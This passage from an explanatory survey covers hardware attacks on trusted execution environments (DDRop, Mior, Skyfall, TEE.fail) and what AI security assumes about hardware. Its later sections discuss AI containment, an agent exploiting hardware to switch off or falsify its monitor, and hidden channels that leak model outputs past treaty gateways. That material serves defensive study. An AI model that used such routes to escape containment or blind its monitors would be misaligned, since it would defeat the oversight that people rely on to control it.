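Parts for one interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting labour. The attacker needs control of the host and one short visit to install the board, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

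The attack on TDX targets the protected page tables. When the TDX module sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries. DDRop drops these writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker had left in that memory. The attacker's own protected virtual machine can then use any physical address in the server, as Seaborn and Dullien's program could after a bit flip altered its page table. DDRop doesn't need to find a weak cell, and the team describes this step as completely reliable.

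De Meulemeester and colleagues first used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The attacker can't encrypt data with the victim's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random bits, and the debug bit has a 50% chance of being 1. If attempts are independent, at least one in five succeeds about 97% of the time. Afterwards the attacker restores the original data, and the victim's attestation reports look normal.

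The other use was to forge a launch measurement. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its measurement with that of trusted software. The genuine chip's TDX module then signs a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the signing key.

TDX's optional stronger mode would prevent the debug attack but not the forged attestation. It adds check codes that expose data written with the wrong key. In the forgery, the attacker changes only data that belongs to their own virtual machine, so the key is correct. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also limits the debug result to the default mode. DDRop interferes with virtual machines under SEV-SNP too, but the team reports forged attestation only for TDX.

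### Mior and Skyfall: attacks without a visit

Two attacks on SEV-SNP that became widely known in November 2026 need no interposer. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the server), plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor. Skyfall needs no physical access, and neither does Mior if the server already has a suitable card.

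*Mior* (2026) describes how a team at ETH Zurich prevented the PSP from setting up the Reverse Map Table. As the server starts, the attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that some of the PSP's writes go to a graphics card's memory. When the PSP reads the values back, the card returns them correctly and start-up finishes without an error. But the real table in main memory still has gaps, including the entry that should protect the table itself.

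The hypervisor could then rewrite the table. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that in all 1,000 attempts, the team turned on debugging in a virtual machine that was set to disallow it, and read and changed the machine's memory. The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding enabled.

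The team ran Mior on one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. The team suspects that Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors are also vulnerable, but it had no set-up that let it change the BIOS for those processors. Changing the BIOS may therefore be difficult for some attackers, though a company that owns thousands of servers is better placed to do it than a university.

Mior and STALEUS belong to a series of attacks in which the hypervisor reconfigures the connections inside AMD's chips. STALEUS causes a freshness failure without touching the memory wires. Schlüter and Shinde changed a setting so that the PSP ignored data in the main processor's caches. The PSP then read old values from main memory, and the caches could later overwrite what the PSP had written. This let the researchers turn on debugging in a virtual machine that had passed attestation, on both Zen 4 and Zen 5.

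Skyfall is a transient execution attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich and Google. AMD processors save time by using a short hash of an address to guess where data sits in the nearest cache. *SKYFALL* explains that two addresses can share a hash, so a read from the attacker's own memory can briefly return someone else's data. If the hypervisor makes a protected virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the cache, where the attacker can reach it this way.

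The team recovered register values and a disk encryption key from a test virtual machine. To capture the key, they altered the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to run the victim one step at a time until the key appeared, but they did not need it in this test.

| Attack | Equipment | Physical access | Control of the host | Main result |
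|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | about $10 | brief | yes | false measurement on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | under $50 | yes | yes | reads and changes SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | about $1,000 | yes | yes | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | yes | yes | keys from TDX and SEV-SNP; false claims about GPUs |
| DDRop | $159 | one brief visit | yes | reads TDX memory; false measurement on TDX |
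| Mior | a device such as a graphics card | no | hypervisor and BIOS | reads and changes SEV-SNP memory; false measurement |
| Skyfall | none | no | hypervisor | register contents, including a disk key |

AMD released firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall in August. It planned to send server makers the remaining updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers are probably still waiting. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November.

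### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD fixed Mior and Skyfall because, under its published threat model, SEV-SNP is meant to resist a malicious hypervisor and BIOS. But AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, an attack on the memory wires. Its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that "physical vector attacks are out of scope." AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on an attack that needs access to the motherboard. According to the Ethereum forum post, Intel also excludes physical attacks, and microcode can't repair Intel's memory encryption.

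The manufacturers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. They published these limits before the attacks appeared, and no product resists every attack. Every interposer attack described here requires both control of the host and physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals who break in over the internet. Excluding physical attacks also lets the products protect hundreds of gigabytes of memory at a speed customers will accept.

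De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building where the servers are kept. They list several ways to get physical access, including a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, and a government that compels the company to cooperate. Their argument is even stronger for networks like BuilderNet, where the operator may be a stranger who keeps the server at home.

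The products' design also weakens the manufacturers' case for excluding physical attacks. According to Wilke's 2025 doctoral thesis, access restrictions are meant to stop software attacks, and memory encryption is meant to stop physical ones. If physical attacks are out of scope, there is little reason to encrypt memory. Encryption still defeats a thief who removes a memory module and tries to read it elsewhere, so the exclusion in effect covers attacks on a running server. A customer could easily miss that distinction in a product sold as protection from the operator.

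The exclusion matters little to a clinic that mainly fears a break-in at the cloud company or one dishonest administrator working remotely. The clinic would benefit from a TEE as long as the company installs updates and the clinic checks the attestation reports for them. If the clinic distrusts the company itself, attestation on current servers isn't enough, because the company can fake a report with a $159 circuit board.

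The exclusion is hardest to defend for attestation. A company can secure only its own server rooms, and servers elsewhere also hold valid signing keys. Unless customers restrict which machines they accept, how far anyone can trust a report depends on the least secure room that contains such a server.

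## What the security of AI systems assumes about hardware

A developer that wants to keep its model secret, a cloud company that runs strangers' code and a government that signs a treaty on AI all need hardware that doesn't leak information. They face different attackers, so a flaw that is serious for one may hardly matter to another.

| Use | What the hardware has to do | Attacker that matters most | Weakest link |
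|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping model weights secret | hide the weights and their encryption key while the model runs | an insider or a state with access to the server | attestation |
| Running code from customers or AI agents | confine a hostile program to its own memory | an unprivileged program or a co-tenant | the GPU and its driver |
| Verifying an agreement on AI computing | let data out only through monitored cables | the owner of the data centre | the model's own answers |

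### Keeping model weights secret

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels, according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | modern processors in a commercial data centre |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort | weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
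| SL3 | criminal gangs and insiders | machines not shared with other organisations |
| SL4 | leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | confidential computing "when available", basic protection against stray signals, a hardware limit on output |
| SL5 | the most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | an isolated network, advanced side-channel defences, proofs that key components are correct |

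Under SL3, no other customer shares the machine, which prevents most of the Rowhammer, cache and Spectre attacks that one cloud customer could use against another. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the host or can attach a probe.

Many of the experts thought it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the weights are large and the channels slow. RAND considers it more plausible to steal a key that decrypts the weights. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year, which for a terabyte of weights is about 1,600 bytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to extract the weights but only a fiftieth of a second to extract a 32-byte key. The thief would still need an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup.

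The experts disagreed about side channels more than about most topics, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. In RAND's design, a trusted execution environment (TEE) creates the key and never releases it. The TEE runs only code that auditors have approved, and that code returns only the model's answer. RAND added that the TEE must resist physical attacks, which the TEEs in GPUs did not.

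A developer with thousands of servers has to decide which of them may decrypt the model's weights, and would normally rely on attestation. DDRop forged attestation with a $159 circuit board, so an insider could get a backdoored machine approved. Dedicated servers don't prevent this, because the insider already has access to them.

### What has followed RAND's levels

RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force says about 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from leading AI developers.

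The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The first version covers buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to arrange. It also notes that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and check code, so an attack on that TEE can also undermine the GPU's protection. The standard points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the main processor.

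The US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper for AI security controls in August 2025 and took early comments on an outline until February 2026. NIST says the controls are voluntary. Developers' engineers have helped to write the Task Force's standard, but developers don't have to follow that either. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. The Task Force's own target suggests that SL5 is still years away.

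### Running code that nobody has checked

A cloud company lets customers run almost any program, and an AI agent may write a program and run it before anyone has read it. In both cases, a potential attacker can already run code on the machine, which most Rowhammer and Spectre attacks require.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, considered how to test an advanced AI system that might try to escape. They searched public records of software flaws and found a critical flaw from the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual machine system they checked. They were especially worried about GPU drivers, which are complicated and need direct access to the hardware. The later GPUBreach attack supported this concern by using flipped bits in GPU memory to exploit a bug in Nvidia's driver.

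Giving each customer a separate machine protects customers from each other, but an agent may still share its machine with the software that monitors it, and a successful attack could switch the monitor off or falsify its records. Running the monitor on a different machine would help more. Babcock and colleagues similarly point out that an air gap, which disconnects a test machine from the internet, doesn't protect the test results, the monitoring or the hardware itself.

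*Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor whose designers assume that a hostile AI model may study the hardware it runs on. Nevo expects AI models to make human attackers with fewer resources more capable, which would weaken the argument that hardware attacks are too difficult for most people.

### Keeping information out of a computation

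Some people who work on AI safety argue that it is easier to keep information out of a computation than to keep it in. Someone outside can measure the machine's timing, heat, sound and radio emissions, but a program inside has only its inputs and the results of its own calculations. If the machine works correctly and the calculation is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), the program can't tell whether it is running in a hospital or on a ship.

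This is noninterference in which the outside world is the secret. For example, a developer could train an AI model on simulated physics this way and be confident that it had learned nothing about viruses or human psychology. Blockchains already run programs deterministically because many computers have to agree on every result.

The main objection is that a program may still find a way to measure time. Cloudflare withheld precise clocks from its customers' scripts, but researchers used the network to measure time instead. Without the network, a program could still use other sources, such as the order in which parallel tasks finish. Faulty memory could be another source, because whether a bit flips depends partly on temperature and timing, which are external to the program.

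Supporters reply that memory errors are very rare, citing rates of 0.2 to 20 per billion hours of use for each device. At those rates, a training run of three million device-hours would have at most a 6% chance of even one error. But those rates are for accidental errors, and Rowhammer lets a program cause errors deliberately. GPUThor produced tens of thousands on a single card. The supporters' argument is sound only if the machine computes correctly, an assumption it shares with the other defences. It also offers little help with an agent that needs the internet to do its job.

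### Monitoring every cable

Suppose two countries agree to limit what they do with AI, and each lets the other monitor its data centres. The owner of a data centre might run a forbidden job and try to send the results past the monitors. This is Lampson's confinement problem for a whole data centre, with an attacker who owns all the hardware.

A TEE could report which programs had run, but both countries would have to trust the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, published at Oxford in 2026) proposes a gateway that does not need that trust. It sits on every cable into and out of the data centre, hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the other country. The owner keeps the data, and an inspector can later ask for the data behind a particular hash. A secure facility then checks that data by rerunning the calculation.

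The owner could still hide messages in each packet's labels, some of which contain numbers the sender can choose freely. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two with XOR. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing. Splitters in the optical fibres give both sides a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment without interfering.

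The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Rounding errors can differ slightly when a GPU repeats a calculation, so the inspector has to accept small discrepancies. The owner can exploit this by choosing between words that the model considers almost equally good. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this hides about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

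200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days in the worst case, when every GPU is fully occupied and the owner controls all the answers. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and the paper cites software from DeepSeek that does so for a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

A demonstration gateway should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts alone should cost much less. Its developers have so far tested only a software simulation, which handled 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

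### Suppressing leaks through walls, pipes and power lines

The gateway is useful only if data can't leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave radio, power lines and heat to others. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the faster of these routes. It uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data a noisy channel can carry:

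*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. To keep a one-gigahertz radio band below 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Because the monitoring country generates the noise, it can subtract that noise from its own recordings and listen for hidden transmissions, which the owner can't do.

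| Route | Possible speed (bits per second) | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 at close range, using ordinary memory chips | metal enclosures, jammers, receivers |
| Sound in air | 800,000 over 0.7 metres, using special transmitters | metal sheets, sensors, inspections |
| Sound through solids | 17 million through 6 centimetres of steel | gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing supports |
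| Electrical signals in cooling water | hundreds of thousands (estimate) | electrical grounding, a tank where the water falls through air |
| Power cables | 1,000 using software alone; millions with a hidden modem | filters, jamming, monitoring |
| Optical fibre | millions (estimate) | equipment that receives and retransmits every signal |

MIRI puts the cost of parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of servers, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more. Inspectors might take racks apart to look for hidden transmitters, and dismantling ten would put tens of millions of dollars of hardware at risk each time. If a fraction *p* of the racks contain a transmitter and inspectors never miss one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

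1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A random sample of ten racks has a 65% chance of including at least one rigged rack if one in ten is rigged, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred is. MIRI therefore relies partly on deterrence, since an owner caught even once could lose the agreement. MIRI is unsure whether even a destructive search would give inspectors the advantage.

To keep costs down, the design tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years. But that limit applies to each group of eight racks, and 200,000 GPUs would fill about 350 groups. If every group leaked at the full rate and the signals got out of the building, the model could be leaked in under four days, though so many transmitters would be harder to hide. Text is a greater concern, because one group could send 54 megabytes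 a day, enough for dozens of books. The design could therefore stop the owner from moving a secret model out of the building but not the written results of secret research.

The proposal comes from a three-week study, and MIRI expects governments to want a prototype first. Money spent on enclosures would also achieve little while the model could send out 40 million bits per second in its answers.

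### The dispute over practical importance

People in AI safety have argued for at least a decade about how much these attacks matter. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, warned that a hardware fault such as Rowhammer could defeat even a program written in a language that prevents memory errors. Babcock also said in a talk that a program that never calls a networking function can't connect to a network unless it exploits a bug in software or hardware. A proof of isolation therefore holds only if its assumptions about the chip are true, as seL4's developers acknowledge about their own proofs.

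One engineer replies that people treat Rowhammer as decisive in arguments about whether a system can ever be secure. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target, and hammer its memory without interruption for minutes or days, all without crashing the machine or being stopped by any error correction. The attack fails against a system that runs three separate computers and takes the majority result every time. The engineer adds that real attackers succeed by leaving infected USB sticks for people to find.

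This argument is good for a satellite or a factory controller, which can run fixed code from read-only memory and ignore unexpected messages. It is much weaker for the machines that run AI, because cloud companies exist to run other people's code and an attacker can rent the same model of server to practise on. Phoenix could succeed in under two minutes, and GPUThor got past error correction. Running every AI calculation on three sets of GPUs would roughly triple the cost.

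The public record of attacks supports the engineer's position. There is no publicly confirmed case of Rowhammer in a real incident, whereas RAND cites a database in which at least 186 of the vulnerabilities discovered in 2022 had been exploited by January 2024. But spies have used physical side channels. In one of RAND's examples, the CIA placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states, so the lack of confirmed cases is better evidence about ordinary criminals than about the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

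Cost also explains why most attackers prefer software. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. The parts for DDRop cost far less, but DDRop requires a visit to each server, while the buyer of the Chrome flaw can use it from anywhere and on many computers until someone fixes it. A state that already has a collection of software flaws pays very little extra to use one again.

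An attacker who can get in through an unpatched driver has no reason to spend days looking for weak memory cells. Hardware attacks become more attractive when the software is small and well tested, or when the attacker owns the machine. A data centre owner trying to evade a treaty already has access to its own servers, and no software update will stop it from attaching a circuit board to them.

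## What the attacks share, where they differ and what defends against them

Some of these attacks work from a web page, and others need a circuit board inside the server. The table compares twelve of the best documented. The speeds come from the researchers' own tests, often on machines running little else. The last column shows where each attack has to be fixed.

| Attack | Attacker needed | What it breaks | Boundary crossed | Speed shown | Repair |
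|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (Rowhammer on DDR5) | unprivileged | integrity, then secrecy | program and kernel | full control in 109 seconds | firmware can raise the refresh rate; exact counting needs new memory |
| GPUThor (Rowhammer on a GPU) | unprivileged | integrity, then secrecy | GPU program and host | four days to find flips, then under two minutes | new memory |
| Prime+Probe in Google's cloud | co-tenant | secrecy | two customers | most of a one-time number in 19 seconds | software, for encryption keys |
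| Meltdown | unprivileged | secrecy | program and kernel | 503 kilobytes per second | software, then new processors |
| Spectre variant 1 | unprivileged, or a web script | secrecy | a check inside one program | 10 kilobytes per second | software, one check at a time |
| VMScape | co-tenant | secrecy | virtual machine and host program | 32 bytes per second | software |
| LoongLeak | unprivileged or co-tenant | secrecy | two programs or virtual machines | 4.5 megabytes per second between virtual machines | software reduces it; new processors remove it |
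| Hertzbleed | anyone who can send the server requests | secrecy | server and network | a key in 36 hours | software, one program at a time |
| Plundervolt | host | integrity, then secrecy | enclave and operating system | an AES key in a few minutes | firmware |
| Mior | host | integrity and secrecy | protected virtual machine and hypervisor | worked in all 1,000 attempts | firmware |
| TEE.fail | host and physical | secrecy, then attestation | protected virtual machine and operator | 3 to 15 minutes | new processors |
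| BarraCUDA | physical | secrecy | AI chip and its buyer | ten days of recording, then six minutes per weight | new chips or slower software |

Rowhammer and Plundervolt break integrity first, and the attacker can then read secrets too. An attack that only reads memory changes nothing by itself, but a stolen password or signing key may let the attacker make changes later.

How hard an attack is to repair depends more on whether the chip already has a control that software can use than on how much access the attacker needs. Such controls include an instruction that flushes the predictor and a setting that locks the voltage. Phoenix needs only an ordinary program, but the complete repair is new memory. Firmware fixes Mior, even though that attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS.

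### The argument behind the attacks

All twelve attacks fit one argument:

1. Someone has proved, or simply assumed, that isolation holds on a model of the chip.
2. The real chip does things that the model leaves out.
3. An attacker can observe or trigger some of those things, and they involve data that the attacker has no right to read or change.

Isolation can therefore fail on the real chip even though every rule in the model still holds.

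The second premise is true of any chip, because no model covers every electron, and it is harmless on its own. Researchers have to establish the third by experiment. ColumnDisturb, for example, is a real effect but still too slow to help an attacker much.

GPUBreach is harder to classify because part of it looks like an ordinary software attack. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reproduces a summary that attributes the last step to "newly discovered memory-safety bugs" in Nvidia's driver. The attacker first flips a bit in a page table to take over the GPU's memory, which would work even if the driver had no bugs. The attacker needs that control to write the message that triggers the driver bugs and gives access to the host. Taking over the GPU's memory is therefore a hardware attack, while taking over the host with the IOMMU on requires both the bit flip and the driver bugs.

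The driver bug also has the same form as the hardware flaw. The driver's programmers assumed that only a trusted controller could write those messages, but that wasn't always true on the real GPU. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the team confirmed the driver flaw on other Nvidia GPUs and driver versions. Patching it is worthwhile even on cards where nobody has flipped a bit, because an attacker might reach the same bug by corrupting GPU memory in another way.

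This example shows that the argument is too general, since it also describes many software bugs. Hardware attacks differ from these bugs in that they can still work when every line of code matches its specification.

### What seL4's proofs assume about the chip

A proof that software is secure has to include a model of the chip underneath. seL4's developers publish what their proofs assume, and many of the attacks violate an item on the list:

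- **The hardware behaves as the model predicts.** Rowhammer makes memory return values that nobody wrote.
- **The chip runs within its operating conditions.** Plundervolt lowers the voltage until multiplication fails.
- **No other device accesses memory directly, or the devices that do are well behaved.** The Thunderhammer attack used a plug-in device to hammer memory.
- **The model includes every channel through which information can flow.** Cache attacks, Spectre and Hertzbleed all use channels outside it.

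Only the proof of confidentiality depends on the last assumption, so a cache attack doesn't affect the proofs of correctness and integrity. A flipped bit can undermine all three.

The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the kernel's management of caches and address translation are correct. The developers think these gaps can be closed in principle, because other groups have verified similar code. Proofs can't remove the assumptions about physics, because mathematics can't show that a piece of silicon matches its description. Someone has to check that by other means, such as testing.

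### Time protection and its price

Time protection gives each customer a separate share of the state that affects speed, or resets that state when a core switches from one customer to another. Sison describes the drawbacks of both methods on current hardware in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

Cache colouring divides the shared cache by choosing which memory pages each customer gets, which ties a customer's share of the cache to their share of memory. In a cache with 16 colours, each colour covers a sixteenth of the cache and a sixteenth of main memory. A customer who needs half of the memory has to take eight colours, and so gets half of the cache, even if their program hardly benefits from it.

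The small caches and predictors inside a core can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to reset them. On the x86 processor that the seL4 researchers tested, no instruction could flush the nearest cache without also flushing every larger one, which was too slow. In some cases they filled a cache with known data instead. Sison says the team can't verify that this works without an accurate model of how each cache decides what to discard, which would be a lot to ask of a manufacturer.

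The missing features now exist on Cheshire, a research platform based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use to design a processor. Cheshire has an instruction that resets the core's hidden state and then waits until a set time. Its shared cache has partitions of adjustable size, and the kernel can flush each one separately.

Time protection separates customers from each other, but it doesn't separate the parts of one program. If a browser puts two websites in the same process, a script from one can still use Spectre variant 1 to read data from the other. Time protection also does nothing about flipped bits or data-dependent power use.

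### A contract for what a chip may leak

Programmers who write constant-time code have to know which instructions are safe, but ordinary manuals don't list them. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives the example of HACL*, an encryption library with mathematical proofs of its security. The proofs assume that multiplying integers always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older x86 chips.

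A hardware–software leakage contract fills this gap by listing what each instruction may reveal. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains the idea with a toy processor that has two instructions. One loads a fixed number into a register, which takes one cycle. The other divides one number by another, which takes 32 cycles, or only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract for this processor is:

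*C*(load a number) = nothing

*C*(divide *a* by *b*) = whether *b* is 0 or 1

Let *s* be the contents of registers and memory when a program starts. Let *C*(*s*) be the list of everything the contract says the program may reveal as it runs, and let *O*(*s*) be what the attacker observes, which here is the cycle in which each instruction finishes. The processor meets the contract if, for every *s* and *s′*, with the caches and predictors starting in the same condition,

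if *C*(*s*) = *C*(*s′*), then *O*(*s*) = *O*(*s′*)

Suppose a program divides by a secret number. If the secret is 7 or 42, the contract gives "no" and the division takes 32 cycles. If the secret is 1, the contract gives "yes" and the division takes one cycle. The timing leaks only this yes-or-no answer, which the contract allows.

A contract that revealed only *a* would be wrong for this processor, because it would give the same list for dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42, even though the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

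The programmer has to write code for which *C*(*s*) is the same whatever the secret is. If the chip also meets the contract, *O*(*s*) is the same too, so the program satisfies noninterference on the real chip. Chip designers can't achieve this alone, because a program that waits one second when a secret bit is 1 and a hundred seconds when it is 0 will leak on any processor.

Contract writers also have to be careful about what they leave unspecified. Engineers usually call a chip correct if it does any one of the things its specification allows. Lau and colleagues point out that which one it does could depend on a secret, for example if the chip responds to an interrupt immediately only when a secret bit is 1. LoongLeak exploited this kind of gap, in register bits that the manual left undefined.

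### Bringing wrong guesses into the model

The toy processor doesn't guess. For processors that do, Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, compare two lists for the same program. *N*(*s*) contains the memory addresses and jumps that an observer would see if the processor never guessed. *S*(*s*) also contains those it reaches after guessing wrongly. The program satisfies speculative noninterference if, for any two starting states with the same public data,

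if *N*(*s*) = *N*(*s′*), then *S*(*s*) = *S*(*s′*)

In other words, guessing must not reveal anything that the program wouldn't have revealed anyway.

In the clinic's service that looks up room numbers, the secret at address 130 might be 7 in one case and 9 in the other. The service rejects room 30 both times, so *N* is the same. After a wrong guess, the processor fetches entry 7 or entry 9 of the table, so *S* differs and the program fails. If the compiler adds a mask that turns the secret into 0 after a wrong guess, the processor fetches entry 0 both times and the program passes. The team used its tool, Spectector, to prove that a mask of this kind works on a similar example compiled with Clang, a widely used compiler.

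Manufacturers rarely document their predictors, so Spectector treats every guess as wrong and also explores what happens after the correct path resumes. Its proofs therefore cover any branch predictor, up to a chosen limit on how far the processor runs ahead, but they don't cover types of guess that the tool doesn't model. Tools that check each type of guess separately will also miss leaks that appear only when two types go wrong together, such as a guess about a branch and a guess about whether a read and an earlier write use the same address.

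Passing this test alone doesn't make a program safe. A program that openly uses a secret to choose an address can pass, because *N* already differs. Encryption software therefore has to be constant-time as well.

### Which processors meet a contract

Nobody has publicly proved that a mainstream commercial processor meets a leakage contract. Outsiders can't try, because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks the processors are probably also too complex for their own designers to verify with current methods.

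Researchers have succeeded with small open processors, including Ibex and DarkRISCV. Lau and colleagues went further and proved a contract for a processor with branch prediction and interrupts, then combined that proof with one about a compiled encryption program. Together they form a single computer-checked theorem that the program's secrets don't affect the circuit's timing. The processor runs one thread and supports only a few instructions, and the theorem doesn't cover power use or physical attacks.

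Another approach is to derive a contract from an existing design. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) does this automatically, but people must first suggest the possible leaks, and the method doesn't cover instructions that the processor runs only because of a wrong prediction.

Manufacturers offer narrower guarantees. In Arm's DIT mode and Intel's DOIT mode, certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. With DIT off, Arm guarantees nothing about the timing of any instruction. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) provides a similar guarantee that always applies, but it excludes loads, stores and conditional branches. None of the three guarantees rules out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke describes turning them into precise contracts as an open problem.

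Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios (2025), in *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution*, want one specification to cover both the results a processor computes and the information it leaks, so that a processor vulnerable to Meltdown would count as incorrect. This is reasonable, but manufacturers would first have to agree on what an attacker can observe. A chip vulnerable to Hertzbleed could still meet a specification that covers only the cache.

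### What the general remedies remove, and what they cost

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate machine for each customer | attacks by co-tenants | the customer's own untrusted code, host attackers, physical attackers | idle machines |
| Core scheduling (one customer on a core at a time) | leaks between customers' threads on one core | shared caches and memory | idle threads |
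| Partitioned or flushed caches | cache timing between customers | flipped bits, power use, leaks within a program | less cache for each customer, slower switching |
| Exact activation counting | ordinary Rowhammer, if the limit is low enough | possibly RowPress and ColumnDisturb | new memory, slower changes of row |
| Stronger error-correcting codes | silent errors, while flips are scarce | crashes, attacks that cause more flips | extra memory for check bits |
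| Error counters | nothing directly, but they can reveal hammering | attacks that only read | someone has to respond quickly |

Separate machines remove the most attacks, and they don't depend on knowing which attack comes next. They cost more because they sit idle part of the time. Suppose ten customers each need a whole machine for a fifth of the time, at unrelated moments. Five shared machines would be enough 99.4% of the time, so giving each customer a separate one doubles the hardware. The difference is smaller if everyone is busy at the same hours. The extra cost may be worth paying for a clinic with confidential scans, but it would be harder to justify for a service that runs thousands of short scripts.

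Core scheduling slows the machine less but can leave the hypervisor, which all customers share, unprotected. L1TF Reloaded succeeded on Google Cloud even though no two customers were running on the same core, because the attacker still shared a core with the hypervisor.

A stronger code would help against GPUThor, but for how long depends on the number of flips. Nvidia's code apparently repairs one flip and detects two. Codes that also detect three exist, but they need two bytes of check bits for every 16 bytes of data instead of one. An attacker would then need four flips in the same word to get past the code unnoticed. If *n* flips land at random among *N* words, the expected number of words with four is about *n*⁴ ÷ (24 × *N*³). For the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the tests, this gives

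94,400⁴ ÷ (24 × (16.78 million)³) ≈ 0.0007

compared with about 0.5 words with three flips. But an attack that produced ten times as many flips would raise the figure 10,000-fold, to about seven. A stronger code also wouldn't prevent the crashes, or close the 10-millisecond gap that follows a detected error.

Error counters look more useful than people usually assume. On the A6000, the four banks in the GPUThor tests hold about 33.6 million words. If an operator stopped any program after 1,000 corrected errors, the chance that two of those flips had already hit the same word would be about 1.5%. With a limit of 100, it would be about 0.015%. Accidental errors are rare enough that a healthy card should hardly ever reach either limit.

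These figures assume that the attacker doesn't already know which of the card's memory cells are weak. Someone who had mapped them earlier, slowly enough to avoid the alarm, could go straight to the useful ones. The operator also has to respond within minutes, and the counters record nothing if the cloud company has left ECC off.

### Why repairs arrive late

Oleksenko and colleagues reported their leaks to AMD in June 2024, and AMD published them 13 months later. AMD said at first that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the two most serious ones. In November 2026, 29 months after AMD was first told, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported that Zen 5 was affected by both and by a related third flaw.

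Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, but customers still had to protect the programs inside their own. They had to install an operating system patch, then stop and start the virtual machine, because restarting only the operating system wasn't enough. Google didn't explain how to tell when a machine was ready for this step. Debian, a popular version of Linux, had fixed the third flaw only in its unstable test version. Nobody had reported a real attack, and Google rated the risk as medium, so the delay may have done no harm. But the fix for a more dangerous flaw would have to pass through the same chain of companies.

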